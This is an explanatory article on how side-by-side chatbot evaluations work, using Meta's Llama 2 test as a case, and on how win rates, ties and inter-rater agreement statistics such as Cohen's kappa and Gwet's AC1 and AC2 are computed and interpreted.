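# Agreement between human raters in side-by-side chatbot evaluations, and what sways their preferences

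## How a side-by-side chatbot evaluation works

In a side-by-side evaluation, a person called a rater reads two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and says which is better, and often by how much. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins over many prompts. Developers use this kind of test when a prompt has no answer key. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story. No program can easily verify its pace or plot, so a person has to judge it.

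Meta's test of Llama 2-Chat is a well-documented case. Llama 2-Chat is a family of chatbots whose weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) Meta released for anyone to download. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compared it with three other downloadable systems, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna, and with two commercial ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's PaLM. These models are long out of date, but Meta reused much of the procedure a year later.

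### Prompts and answers

The first step is to choose prompts. Meta's team used just over 4,000 to test helpfulness (safety had a separate set of prompts and a separate scale). In the comparison with ChatGPT, 1,917 of them were single-turn, meaning one message from a user. The team collected these by hand in five categories: factual questions, writing and content creation, language assistance, recommendations, and dialogue. The other 2,256 were multi-turn, meaning a conversation that ends with an unanswered user message.

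Raters produced the earlier turns of such a conversation by chatting with ChatGPT, with Llama 2-Chat, with both at once while keeping the better answer at each turn, or with the two in alternation. Touvron and colleagues give fairness as the reason. Presumably they worried that a conversation half written by one chatbot would favor that chatbot when it continued the conversation.

Only the comparisons with commercial models used over 4,000 prompts. The downloadable models were limited to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the team dropped longer prompts from those comparisons, leaving 3,877 for Falcon, 3,307 for Vicuna and 3,210 for MPT. All the dropped prompts were multi-turn. Llama 2-Chat's win rates against MPT and ChatGPT are therefore not strictly comparable, because the MPT comparison excluded longer conversations that the ChatGPT comparison included.

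The set also deliberately left out coding and reasoning prompts, according to the paper, so the win rate does not measure help with programming. The exclusion may not have been complete, because the paper's table of sample prompts includes one about jelly beans in a jar under the heading "Reasoning". Meta filled the gap for the next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes about 7,000 prompts that cover coding, reasoning and three languages besides English, with roughly 60% of them in the hardest of three difficulty levels. The teams building the models had no access to those prompts, which kept them from tuning a model to the test.

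Next, each system answers each prompt. The settings used at this stage can affect the results, including the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions given to the chatbot before the conversation. ChatGPT, PaLM and Falcon came without one, so Meta's team gave them Llama 2-Chat's, an instruction to give helpful, safe and honest answers. When the team repeated the ChatGPT comparison with the same models but no system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%.

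### What the rater sees

The rater sees the prompt and two answers labelled "Model A" and "Model B". These labels hide the systems' names to keep the rater's opinion of OpenAI or Meta from affecting the verdict. Which system appears as Model A is random, so a rater's habit of favouring one side of the screen doesn't always help the same system.

People apparently have only a weak tendency to favor an answer because of its position. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that human raters choosing between four answers slightly favored those further to the right. Language models simulating users in the same experiment showed a much stronger position bias. One kind of simulated user ranked the first answer best in 44.9% of trials and the last answer best in 7.2%. Wang and colleagues had people rate more than 40,000 pairs on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better). The mean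 rating was −0.003, which suggests little or no position effect.

Evaluators shuffle which system's answer appears on which side because it takes no effort. A rater who picks the right-hand answer out of habit will still pick it, but shuffling splits those picks evenly between the two systems. Those picks then pull the win rate towards an even split instead of favouring one system. Some teams do more to hide which system is which. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) kept the record of which was A and which was B in a private file until the rating was over.

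Raters then answer a question comparing the two responses. Meta asked them to consider both and pick the better one, explaining in brackets that this meant "helpful while also being safe and honest". Its question combines three qualities without specifying how to weigh them, so a rater who finds A more helpful and B more honest has to decide which quality matters more.

The rater answers on a seven-point scale. Three options favour A ("much better", "better", "slightly better"), three favour B in the same words, and the middle one is "About the same". In a multi-turn conversation the rater judges only the final answer. Touvron and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their test and suggest it would be more interesting to have people complete a task with the model and rate the whole experience. Because the chatbots being compared did not write the earlier turns, the test would not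 penalise one that loses track of a conversation after ten exchanges of its own. Meta kept the restriction for Llama 3, whose test conversations ran from 2 to 11 turns.

Three raters independently judged each pair of answers. In earlier experiments, using five raters instead of three did not significantly change the results or how much the raters agreed.

### From three ratings to one verdict

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is brief and correct, while answer B is longer and warns that hot water will shrink the wool. The first rater likes the brevity and marks A as slightly better. The second marks the two about the same. The third, who once ruined a jumper, values the warning and marks B as better.

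Which answer wins depends on the rule chosen for counting the ratings. *Language Model Council* (2024), which uses language models in place of human raters, lists three options: taking the majority vote, averaging the scores, or counting every rating separately. If the scale runs from −3 for "A is much better" through 0 for "about the same" to 3 for "B is much better", the three ratings become −1, 0 and 2.

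| Rule | Working | Verdict on this prompt | Wins credited to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | one vote for A, one for a tie, one for B | no majority, so a tie by convention | 0 |
| Average | (−1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 0.33 | B wins narrowly | 1 |
| Average, rounded to a whole number | 0.33 becomes 0 | tie | 0 |
| Every rating counted separately | one win each and one tie | no single verdict | 1/3 |

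Majority voting and averaging can also pick opposite winners. If two raters mark A as slightly better and the third marks B as much better, A wins the majority vote but B wins on average (again by 0.33). Majority voting ignores how strongly raters feel, while averaging lets one strong preference outweigh two weak ones. Averaging also assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as big as the step from "better" to "much better", though nobody has asked the raters whether it is.

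All of this happens at the item level, which concerns the verdict on one prompt. The win rate and any ranking of several systems are system-level results, which cover all prompts together. A quirk in the item-level rule would hardly matter if it affected both systems equally often, but it matters when the systems differ in how they win. For example, a chatbot that is usually slightly better but occasionally terrible will do well under majority voting and worse under averaging.

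Published evaluations use quite different rules for combining ratings. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbots in Indian languages, three raters voted on each pair, and a three-way split counted as a tie. *TreeReview* (2025) counted a full win only when both raters independently preferred the same system. Wang and colleagues gave their raters no "about the same" option. They collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three closest to one another, averaged those and rounded the result, so a tie could arise only when opposite preferences cancelled out. They also discarded pairs on which even those three ratings were more than two points apart. This made sense for building clean training data, which was their purpose, but in a comparison of two chatbots it would remove the prompts on which people disagree most.

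Touvron and colleagues do not say how they combined different raters' judgments of helpfulness. They write only that they "report wins, ties, and losses" from the ratings. The omission looks like an oversight, because in the same paper they say that the majority of three raters decided the safety ratings. Helpfulness may have worked the same way, since they write of winning on a percentage "of the prompts", which suggests one verdict per prompt, but they do not confirm it. They also do not say whether "slightly better" was enough for a win.

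### What counts as a win, and what happens to ties

The second omission matters because Meta, using the same kind of seven-point scale for Llama 3, counted a win only when a rater chose "better" or "much better". Under that definition, the first rater's mild preference for answer A above doesn't count as a win, while the third rater's verdict still counts as a win for B. Win rates from the two papers can be compared only if the 2023 test used the same cut-off.

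Evaluators also need a rule for ties. Against ChatGPT, the largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The 36% win rate represents a narrow lead because its denominator includes ties. Dropping the ties gives a win rate of 53%, and counting each tie as half a win gives 52%. Evaluators use all of these conventions. Touvron and colleagues dropped ties, dividing wins by wins plus losses, in a parallel comparison judged by the language model GPT-4. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* leaves ties out of the win rate and reports the tie rate separately, which seems the most informative approach. *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI design tools, allows a tie to count as half an outcome for each side when it estimates the strength of each system. It also warns against mixing win rates from raw votes with win rates from completed rankings, because a single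 review session can yield many inferred pairs without adding any votes.

Counting a tie as half a win for each chatbot treats it as evidence that the two are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this, using data from arena-style evaluation, in which members of the public type any query they like and vote between two anonymous chatbots. The difficulty and subjectivity of the query predicted ties better than the closeness of the two chatbots' ratings did. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings also improved predictions of votes, including ties, by a relative 1 to 3%. The gain is small, but if ties measured equal ability, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse. Some ties may only mean that the query was too easy to separate the two chatbots, or too hard for the voter to judge.

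### Reliability, validity and precision

Once a win rate is in print, people ask whether to trust it, and they tend to run three separate questions together.

Agreement between raters is one form of reliability, which means that a measurement gives consistent results. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluations of AI systems that people use, distinguishes reliability over time, between versions of a test, and between parts of a test. Side-by-side evaluations mostly report inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters judge the same item. Touvron and colleagues reported scores between 0.37 and 0.55, depending on the pair of systems, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

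Another question is whether the raters judge what the evaluation claims to measure, which is validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links low reliability to random error, which scatters repeated measurements, and low validity to systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction. Raters can agree and still share a systematic error, as when three raters all prefer an answer because it is longer. The Llama 2 test has a mild case of this problem. Its largest model beat ChatGPT on factual questions, but the team found that in some comparisons both answers were correct and the raters had chosen Llama 2-Chat's for its style. Touvron and colleagues therefore warn that these results do not show how often either model makes things up. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of generative AI should learn from the social sciences, where researchers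 routinely check a questionnaire against the concept it is meant to measure.

A confidence interval shows roughly how far the win rate might have moved if Meta's team had drawn another 4,000 prompts of the same kind. The paper reports 95% confidence intervals of between 1% and 2%. The usual formula for the margin either side of a win rate p over n comparisons is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate of 36% over the 4,173 ChatGPT prompts, the margin is 1.5 points if each prompt supplies one verdict. If all 12,519 ratings count separately, which wrongly treats the three ratings of each pair as independent, the margin is 0.8 points and the full interval is 1.7 points wide. The first result fits the paper's description if "between 1% and 2%" means the margin, and the second fits if it means the full width, so the intervals don't show how the three ratings were combined either.

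The interval is narrow in either reading, and more prompts would make it narrower, but it accounts only for random sampling error. It would have been just as narrow if every rater had favored longer responses, and changing the system prompt moved the same win rate by several times the interval's width.

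## Measuring agreement on a choice between two options

The reliability scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in the Llama 2 paper come from a formula that subtracts the agreement raters might reach by chance, so they are not the percentages of prompts on which raters agreed. Statisticians have argued for decades about how to estimate chance agreement. The argument is easiest to follow with two raters and two options, "A is better" and "B is better", with no ties. Here, choosing A means preferring system A's answer, whichever side of the screen it appeared on, and likewise for B.

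### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers.

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 40 + 25 = 65 of the 100 prompts, so their raw agreement, the share of rater pairs that give the same answer, is 0.65. The totals at the edges of the table give each rater's category shares, or how often that rater chose each option. Rater 1 chose A on 60% of prompts and rater 2 on 55%.

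Whether 0.65 is any good depends on what raters could get without doing the work. Two people tossing coins would agree on about half the prompts. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, compares this luck to a bonus, which raises the percentage without showing that the raters can do the task. Chance-corrected coefficients try to take the bonus away, and they share one form:

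coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coefficient divides how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance by how far it could have exceeded chance. Raters who always agree get 1, raters who agree as often as expected by chance get 0, and raters who agree less often than that get a negative number. The coefficients differ almost entirely in how they estimate chance agreement.

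Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is the best known. Cohen kept each rater's category shares and worked out how often the two would agree if their choices had nothing to do with each other. If rater 1 chooses A on a share p1 of the prompts and rater 2 on a share p2, then

chance agreement for kappa = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

In the table, the agreement expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.29. Two raters who chose independently, but favored each option as often as these two did, would have agreed on about 51 of the 100 prompts. The actual raters agreed on 65, which is 14 more out of a possible 49.

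How often two raters choose each option limits how much they can disagree. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, consider two raters who each choose option A 90% of the time. Each chooses option B on only 10 of every 100 prompts, so they can disagree on at most 20 and must agree on at least 80. Raters who choose both options equally often could disagree on every prompt, so 80% agreement would be impressive for them.

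### Scott's pi and larger groups of raters

Scott's pi, from 1955, is slightly older than kappa and uses one pooled category share for both raters. If p is the average of p1 and p2,

chance agreement for pi = p² + (1 − p)²

In the table p is 0.575, chance agreement is 0.511, and pi is 0.28, almost the same as kappa. Pi and kappa differ more when one rater chooses A much more often than the other. Suppose all 35 disagreements had gone the same way, with rater 1 choosing A and rater 2 choosing B. Raw agreement and p would not change, so pi would stay at 0.28. Kappa would rise to 0.36, because rater 1 would now choose A on 75 prompts and rater 2 on 40, and raters choosing independently at those rates would agree less often. It seems odd that a consistent difference in taste should raise a reliability score, and statisticians list this among kappa's faults.

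Fleiss extended Scott's method to any fixed number of raters in 1971. Software usually calls the result Fleiss' kappa, though with two raters it reduces to Scott's pi, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Observed agreement becomes the share of rater pairs who agree on a prompt, averaged over the prompts. If r raters judge a prompt, of whom a choose A and b choose B, that share is

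[a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [r(r − 1)]

With three raters, raw agreement on a prompt is 1 for a unanimous vote and 1/3 for a 2–1 vote, because only one of the three pairs agrees. Three raters who are unanimous on 60 prompts and split on 40 therefore have a raw agreement of 0.60 + 0.40/3 = 0.73. The chance term is the same as Scott's, except that p is now A's share of all 300 ratings. If that share is 0.55, chance agreement is 0.505 and the coefficient is 0.46.

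Fleiss's version needs the same number of ratings for every prompt, which is awkward when raters skip prompts or leave halfway through a project. Krippendorff's alpha allows gaps, any number of raters, and graded scales. A prompt with only one rating drops out, since it contains no pair to compare. For two raters with complete data, alpha uses Scott's chance term and nudges the observed agreement upwards. With n prompts and raw agreement P,

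adjusted agreement = (1 − 1/(2n)) × P + 1/(2n)

In the 100-prompt table, the adjustment raises 0.65 to 0.652, and alpha is 0.287, compared with 0.284 for pi. Feng and Zhao (2016) object in *Do Not Force Agreement* that this rewards small samples, because the same pattern of ratings gets a lower alpha when there are more ratings. The objection seems fair but hardly matters for chatbot evaluations. With 4,000 prompts and a pi of 0.28, alpha is higher than pi by about 0.0001.

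### The kappa paradox

Kappa and pi give odd results when raters choose one option nearly all the time. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) illustrates this with 125 cases that two raters sorted into "plus" and "minus".

| | Rater B: plus | Rater B: minus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: plus | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| Rater A: minus | 2 | 0 | 2 |
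| Total | 120 | 5 | 125 |

The two raters agree on 118 of 125 cases, a raw agreement of 0.944. Yet Scott's pi is −0.029 and kappa is about −0.02, so by either coefficient they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

Rater A chose plus 98.4% of the time and rater B 96% of the time, so two raters choosing independently at those rates would agree by chance on 0.984 × 0.96 + 0.016 × 0.04 = 94.5% of cases. The actual raters agreed about a tenth of a percentage point less often than that. Because only 5.5 percentage points separate chance from perfect agreement, a few different ratings would have changed the coefficient greatly.

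Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, a problem Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) reports an example from diagnoses of personality disorders. Two psychiatric raters interviewed the same ten patients and agreed on nine of them about paranoid personality disorder, but kappa had to be 0 because one rater diagnosed nobody. When a rater uses only one option, observed agreement and kappa's chance agreement both equal the share of cases in which the other rater chose that option.

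I don't think the low score in the 125-case table is as absurd as it first looks.

Each of the seven times one rater chose minus, the other chose plus, so these data give no evidence that the pair could recognise a minus. The figure of 0.944 is a better guide to how often a second rater would confirm the first one's answer.

### Gwet's guessing raters

Gwet blames the paradox on how kappa and pi estimate chance agreement. Both formulas treat every rating as one that might have matched by chance, even when the rater knew the answer. The handbook chapter adds that multiplying two raters' shares gives a probability of agreement only if their ratings are independent, which they plainly aren't when the raters agree most of the time. Vach and Gerke would presumably answer that kappa uses independence only as a benchmark and doesn't assume that real raters behave that way.

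Gwet starts from two premises. Chance agreement requires at least one rater to be guessing, and only some unknown portion of the ratings are guesses. So

chance agreement = P(at least one rater guesses) × P(they agree, given that at least one guesses)

The second probability is 1/2. If one rater chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, the two raters will agree half the time, whether the other rater knows the answer or is also tossing a coin.

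Nobody can observe the probability of guessing directly, so Gwet approximates it from the category shares. Score each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as 0. If p is the average share of A, the variance of these scores is p(1 − p). The variance is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/4, and p = 0.5 is also what pure coin-tossing would produce. Gwet divides the variance by its maximum and uses the result, 4p(1 − p), as the probability of guessing. Then

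chance agreement for AC1 = 1/2 × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

The resulting coefficient, AC1, counts only exact matches, while the related AC2 gives partial credit for near matches. In the 100-prompt table, the chance term is 2 × 0.575 × 0.425 = 0.489, and AC1 is (0.65 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.32, a little above kappa's 0.29. In the 125-case table, p is 0.972, the chance term is 0.054, and AC1 is 0.94.

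When raters use both options about equally, the choice of coefficient hardly matters. The handbook chapter has an example with 100 cases in which raw agreement is 0.75 and the raters put an average of 47.5% of cases in one category. Kappa is 0.51, and pi and AC1 both round to 0.50.

The approximation of how often raters guess is the weak step in the derivation of AC1. It counts an even split between A and B as evidence of guessing, but two equally good chatbots would each win half the prompts even if the raters never guessed. Raters who agreed on every prompt would still get an AC1 of 1, but raters who occasionally made mistakes would get a lower score than the guessing model implies.

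*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (Westover, Westover and Westover, 2024) shows that the approximation is unnecessary. In the guessing model, raters who know the answer never disagree, so every disagreement involves a guess. A guess is as likely to produce agreement as disagreement, so there should be about as many lucky agreements as disagreements, which can be counted directly. In the 100-prompt table, the 35 disagreements imply about 35 lucky agreements among the 65, which gives (0.65 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.46. This is well above AC1's 0.32, although both numbers are based on the same guessing model. In the 125-case table, both methods give 0.94.

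Westover and colleagues also state, apparently by mistake, that the error in Gwet's chance term does not depend on how often each option is the right one. If raters guess on half the prompts, chance agreement should be 0.25. In that case, Gwet's formula gives 0.375 if A is truly better on all the other prompts, and 0.5 if A is better on half of them. Gwet's own analysis also shows that AC1 is furthest from the truth when the right answers are evenly divided.

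### What happens when ratings have no association

Vach and Gerke object that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two unrelated raters disagree. If each rater chooses A with probability p, the chance that rater 1 chooses A and rater 2 chooses B is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same, which gives 2p(1 − p) in total. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which Vach and Gerke call counterintuitive. Krippendorff had made a similar complaint earlier. According to Feng and Zhao, he held that AC1 corrects for chance only when expected agreement equals expected disagreement, which with two options means p = 0.5.

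The objection has practical consequences. Suppose each rater picks A with probability p whatever the prompt, and neither rater's choice carries any information about the other's. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). This is also kappa's chance term, so kappa is 0 for any p short of 0 or 1. For AC1,

AC1 = [1 − 2p(1 − p) − 2p(1 − p)] / [1 − 2p(1 − p)] = [1 − 4p(1 − p)] / [1 − 2p(1 − p)]

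| Probability of choosing A | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.78 |

AC1 can stay high even when two raters disagree as often as possible given how often each picks each option. If each rater chooses option A for 90% of prompts, they must agree on at least 80% of prompts. Vach and Gerke calculate that at this minimum, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

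Gwet's side can reasonably answer that raters who rightly favour A are not guessing. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, A really is better on every prompt. Each rater recognises this on 80% of prompts and tosses a coin on the other 20%, independently of the other rater. Each then chooses A 90% of the time, and the expected counts are the same as for two raters who choose A that often but ignore the prompts. Out of 100 prompts, both choose A on 81, both choose B on 1, and they split on 18. Both raters know the answer on 64% of prompts. At least one guesses on the other 36%, and they agree by luck on half of these. Excluding these lucky agreements, which make up 18% of all prompts, gives (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78, the value of AC1.

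So the same counts can come from raters who usually know the answer and from raters who ignore the question. No formula applied to those counts can distinguish the two groups. Westover and colleagues' method can't either, since it also gives 0.78. An evaluator could learn more by adding some prompts on which B is clearly better and checking whether the raters switch to B.

Gwet also offers a simulation in favour of AC1. The correct rating was "plus" in 95% of cases, and each simulated rater guessed on 5% of cases. Kappa fell short of the true reliability by 32% to 39% on average, depending on the number of cases, while AC1 was within 1%. But as Vach and Gerke point out, Gwet defined "true reliability" using the guessing model from which AC1 is derived, so the simulation was almost certain to favour AC1. It shows that AC1 works if raters behave as the model assumes, which was not the main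 point of disagreement.

Feng and Zhao offer better evidence for that assumption, citing earlier work, including a controlled experiment, in which AC1's estimate of chance agreement rose with task difficulty and alpha's fell. If people guess more on hard tasks, a sensible estimate should rise too. It is less clear that this helps with chatbots, where category shares may be even because the task is hard or because the systems are equally good.

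A real case also seems to count against AC1. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify the designs of 57 clinical trials, and the evaluators put most of them in the "parallel" category. Kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78, and the paper recommends AC1 for general use. Yet it attributes the lopsided ratings partly to the evaluators' lack of the expertise to recognise less common designs. If that is right, some of the agreement came from shared ignorance, and 0.78 is too high.

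In a blind side-by-side test with shuffled sides, raters who ignore the answers have no way to favour one system, so a rater who chooses system A on 90% of prompts must be reacting to something in its answers. This supports Gwet's reading, though the rater may be reacting to length. Vach and Gerke's point still applies in a narrower sense, because the ratings may contain no evidence that raters can identify the prompts on which system B did better.

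When the sides are shuffled, the coefficients depend on whether a team records each choice by system or by side of the screen. Suppose the 125 cases were comparisons of two chatbots, "plus" meant that the rater preferred the stronger one, and both raters saw each pair in the same order. If the team records choices by system, kappa is −0.02. Shuffling puts the stronger chatbot on the left about half the time, so each rater chooses left about half the time. If the team records choices by side, chance agreement therefore falls to about 0.5, and kappa rises to (0.944 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.89. AC1 falls only from 0.94 to 0.89. The verdicts are the same in both calculations, so a published kappa is hard to interpret unless the team explains how it recorded the choices.

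### Verbal labels and what to report

Papers often describe a coefficient in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On their scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". The kappa of 0.29 in the 100-prompt table would be "fair".

Landis and Koch meant these labels for kappa, and Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply them to AC1. When two raters have the same category shares, AC1 is never lower than kappa, and it is often much higher. The unrelated raters who each choose A 90% of the time would have "substantial" agreement by AC1 and none beyond chance by kappa. In a study by Wongpakaran and colleagues, raters agreed on whether 16 of 19 patients had schizoid personality disorder. The study describes this agreement as moderate by kappa (0.57) and substantial by AC1 (0.75). Geijer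 and colleagues also consider the labels inappropriate for AC1, and they warn against comparing kappa values between studies because kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases.

Different patterns of ratings can also produce the same coefficient. AC1 is 0.78 for raters who agree on 82% of prompts and choose A 90% of the time on average, and also for raters who agree on 89% of prompts and choose each option equally often. Kappa is 0 for the first pair, if both raters choose A equally often, and 0.78 for the second. With two options, readers can calculate pi and AC1 from the raw agreement and the average category share, and kappa if they also have each rater's own shares. Publishing those figures beside the coefficient takes one line in a table and lets readers who disagree about how to correct for chance use the formula they prefer. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more measures,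 which should support the same conclusion. When they don't, the category shares will often explain why.

With three or more raters, a paper also has to define raw agreement. Zec and colleagues report a raw agreement of 0.842 and an AC1 of 0.881 on whether each trial randomised individuals or whole communities. The two scores can't rest on the same observed agreement, because correcting for chance can only lower an imperfect score. The raw figure matches the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed (48 of 57). The AC1 appears to have been calculated from the share of agreeing pairs, which is 0.895 and gives an AC1 of 0.88.

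The same paper gives a kappa of 0.042 for this question, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 1, which covers every value kappa can take. According to *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, researchers routinely misuse the standard variance formula for Fleiss's version of kappa, and the formula is not valid for building confidence intervals. Gwet attributes this to its assumption that raters agree no more often than chance. Geijer and colleagues recommend bootstrapping instead, which means recalculating the coefficient on many random resamples of the rated items to see how much it varies.

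## Agreement on graded scales, and how to read the Llama 2 scores

Meta's raters chose among seven options. If only exact matches count as agreement, two raters who both prefer answer A, one slightly and the other strongly, count as disagreeing just as much as two raters who prefer opposite answers. Statisticians usually give partial credit for near misses. The analyst decides how much credit to give, and that choice can change the agreement coefficient a lot.

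### Partial credit

A weight is the credit that a pair of ratings earns, from 0 to 1. Identity weights give credit only for exact matches. Linear weights take off the same amount for each step between the two ratings. Quadratic weights take off an amount that grows with the square of the distance, so small disagreements cost very little. For two ratings d steps apart on a scale with q options,

linear weight = 1 − d / (q − 1)

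quadratic weight = 1 − d² / (q − 1)²

*On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Gwet, 2015) assigns quadratic weights to interval data, where the steps are equal, and proposes different weights for categories that are only ordered. These "ordinal" weights equal 1 − d(d + 1) / (q(q − 1)). On Meta's scale, the four schemes look like this:

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
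| Identity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Ordinal | 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0 |

The three raters who judged the answers about the wine-stained jumper chose "A is slightly better" (−1), "about the same" (0) and "B is better" (2), so the three pairs of raters are one, two and three steps apart. No two raters gave the same verdict, so their average agreement is 0 with identity weights, but it is 0.67 with linear weights and 0.87 with quadratic weights.

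All of these schemes depend only on the distance between ratings, which is awkward for an evaluation that reports a win rate. "A is slightly better" is two steps from both "B is slightly better" and "A is much better". Quadratic weights therefore give both pairs a weight of 0.89, although only the first pair disagrees about which system won.

The choice of weights matters in real data too. Gwet reanalysed data from five observers who had sorted 40 newspaper articles into four ordered categories by how a political challenger was doing. Switching from identity to quadratic weights raised Gwet's coefficient from 0.51 to 0.85 and Fleiss's kappa from 0.47 to 0.75. *Detection of grey zones in inter-rater agreement studies* reports an AC2 of 0.76 with linear weights and 0.88 with quadratic weights for the same table of ratings. *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients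 on the power parameter* says it is well known that quadratic weights tend to give higher values, and adds that the choice of weights can change the conclusion about whether ratings are reproducible.

### How AC2 uses the weights

AC2 has the same form as the other chance-corrected coefficients. Observed agreement is the average credit over all pairs of raters on a prompt, averaged again over the prompts. Gwet defines the chance term as

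chance agreement for AC2 = T / (q(q − 1)) × Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

Here T is the sum of all the weights in the q-by-q table of possible rating pairs, πₖ is the share of ratings in category k, and Σ is the sum over the categories. With two options and identity weights, T is 2 and the formula becomes 2p(1 − p), the chance term for AC1.

The formula is easier to understand as a product of two parts:

chance agreement for AC2 = (T / q²) × [Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (1 − 1/q)]

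T / q² is the average credit two raters would get by choosing at random, with every option equally likely. The part in square brackets corresponds to the probability of guessing in AC1. As in AC1, it is 1 when raters use all the options equally often and 0 when they put everything in one category.

Weighted kappa estimates chance agreement without such a guessing term. It uses the average credit that unrelated raters would earn if they chose each option as often as the real raters did.

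### What raters who ignore the prompt would score

The dispute over AC1 also applies to AC2, and partial credit makes the numbers larger. Suppose raters choose the seven options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", on 5, 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent of prompts, and each rater's choice is independent of the prompt and of the other raters. The scores below come from applying Gwet's formula to these invented shares, not from a study.

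The squares of the shares add up to 0.195, so Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) is 0.805. With quadratic weights, T is 38.11, and the chance term is 38.11 / 42 × 0.805 = 0.730. The average squared distance between two unrelated ratings is twice the variance of the ratings, or 4.2. The largest possible squared distance is 36, so observed agreement is 1 − 4.2/36 = 0.883. AC2 is (0.883 − 0.730) / (1 − 0.730) = 0.57.

The raters' scores are 1.61 steps apart on average, out of a possible 6, which gives an average credit of 0.732 under linear weights. Identity weights give credit only for exact matches, which occur on 19.5% of prompts.

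| Weights | T | Chance term | Observed agreement | AC2 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 7 | 0.134 | 0.195 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Linear | 30.33 | 0.581 | 0.732 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Ordinal | 37 | 0.709 | 0.862 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 38.11 | 0.730 | 0.883 | 0.57 | 0 |

Raters who never read the answers would thus get an AC2 between 0.07 and 0.57, depending on the weights. Their ratings bunch in the middle of the scale, so two raters usually choose nearby options and get more credit for agreement than if they used all seven options equally often, which would give an AC2 of 0 with any of these weights.

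As with AC1, the counts alone can't show whether such raters ignored the answers or recognised that the two were about equally good. An AC2 of 0.5 on a seven-point scale is therefore hard to interpret without the weights and category shares.

### Merging options and dropping ties

An evaluator can also change the score by changing the categories. A win rate needs only wins, ties and losses. Merging the seven options into these three turns the shares above into 35, 30 and 35 percent, and unrelated raters then get an AC1 of 0.004. The high scores in the last table came from partial credit for nearby ratings, which raters don't get from exact matching on three categories with nearly equal shares.

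Now suppose that on 30% of prompts the answers lead both raters to choose the same option, that on the other 70% the raters choose independently, and that each option's overall share of choices stays the same.

| How the same ratings are scored | Unrelated raters | Raters who share a verdict on 30% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven options, identity weights | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Seven options, linear weights | 0.36 | 0.55 |
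| Seven options, quadratic weights | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Win, tie or loss, exact matches | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Ties dropped, exact matches | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The right-hand column contains five scores for one set of ratings, from 0.30 to 0.70. Kappa is 0.30 in the first four rows and 0.38 in the last.

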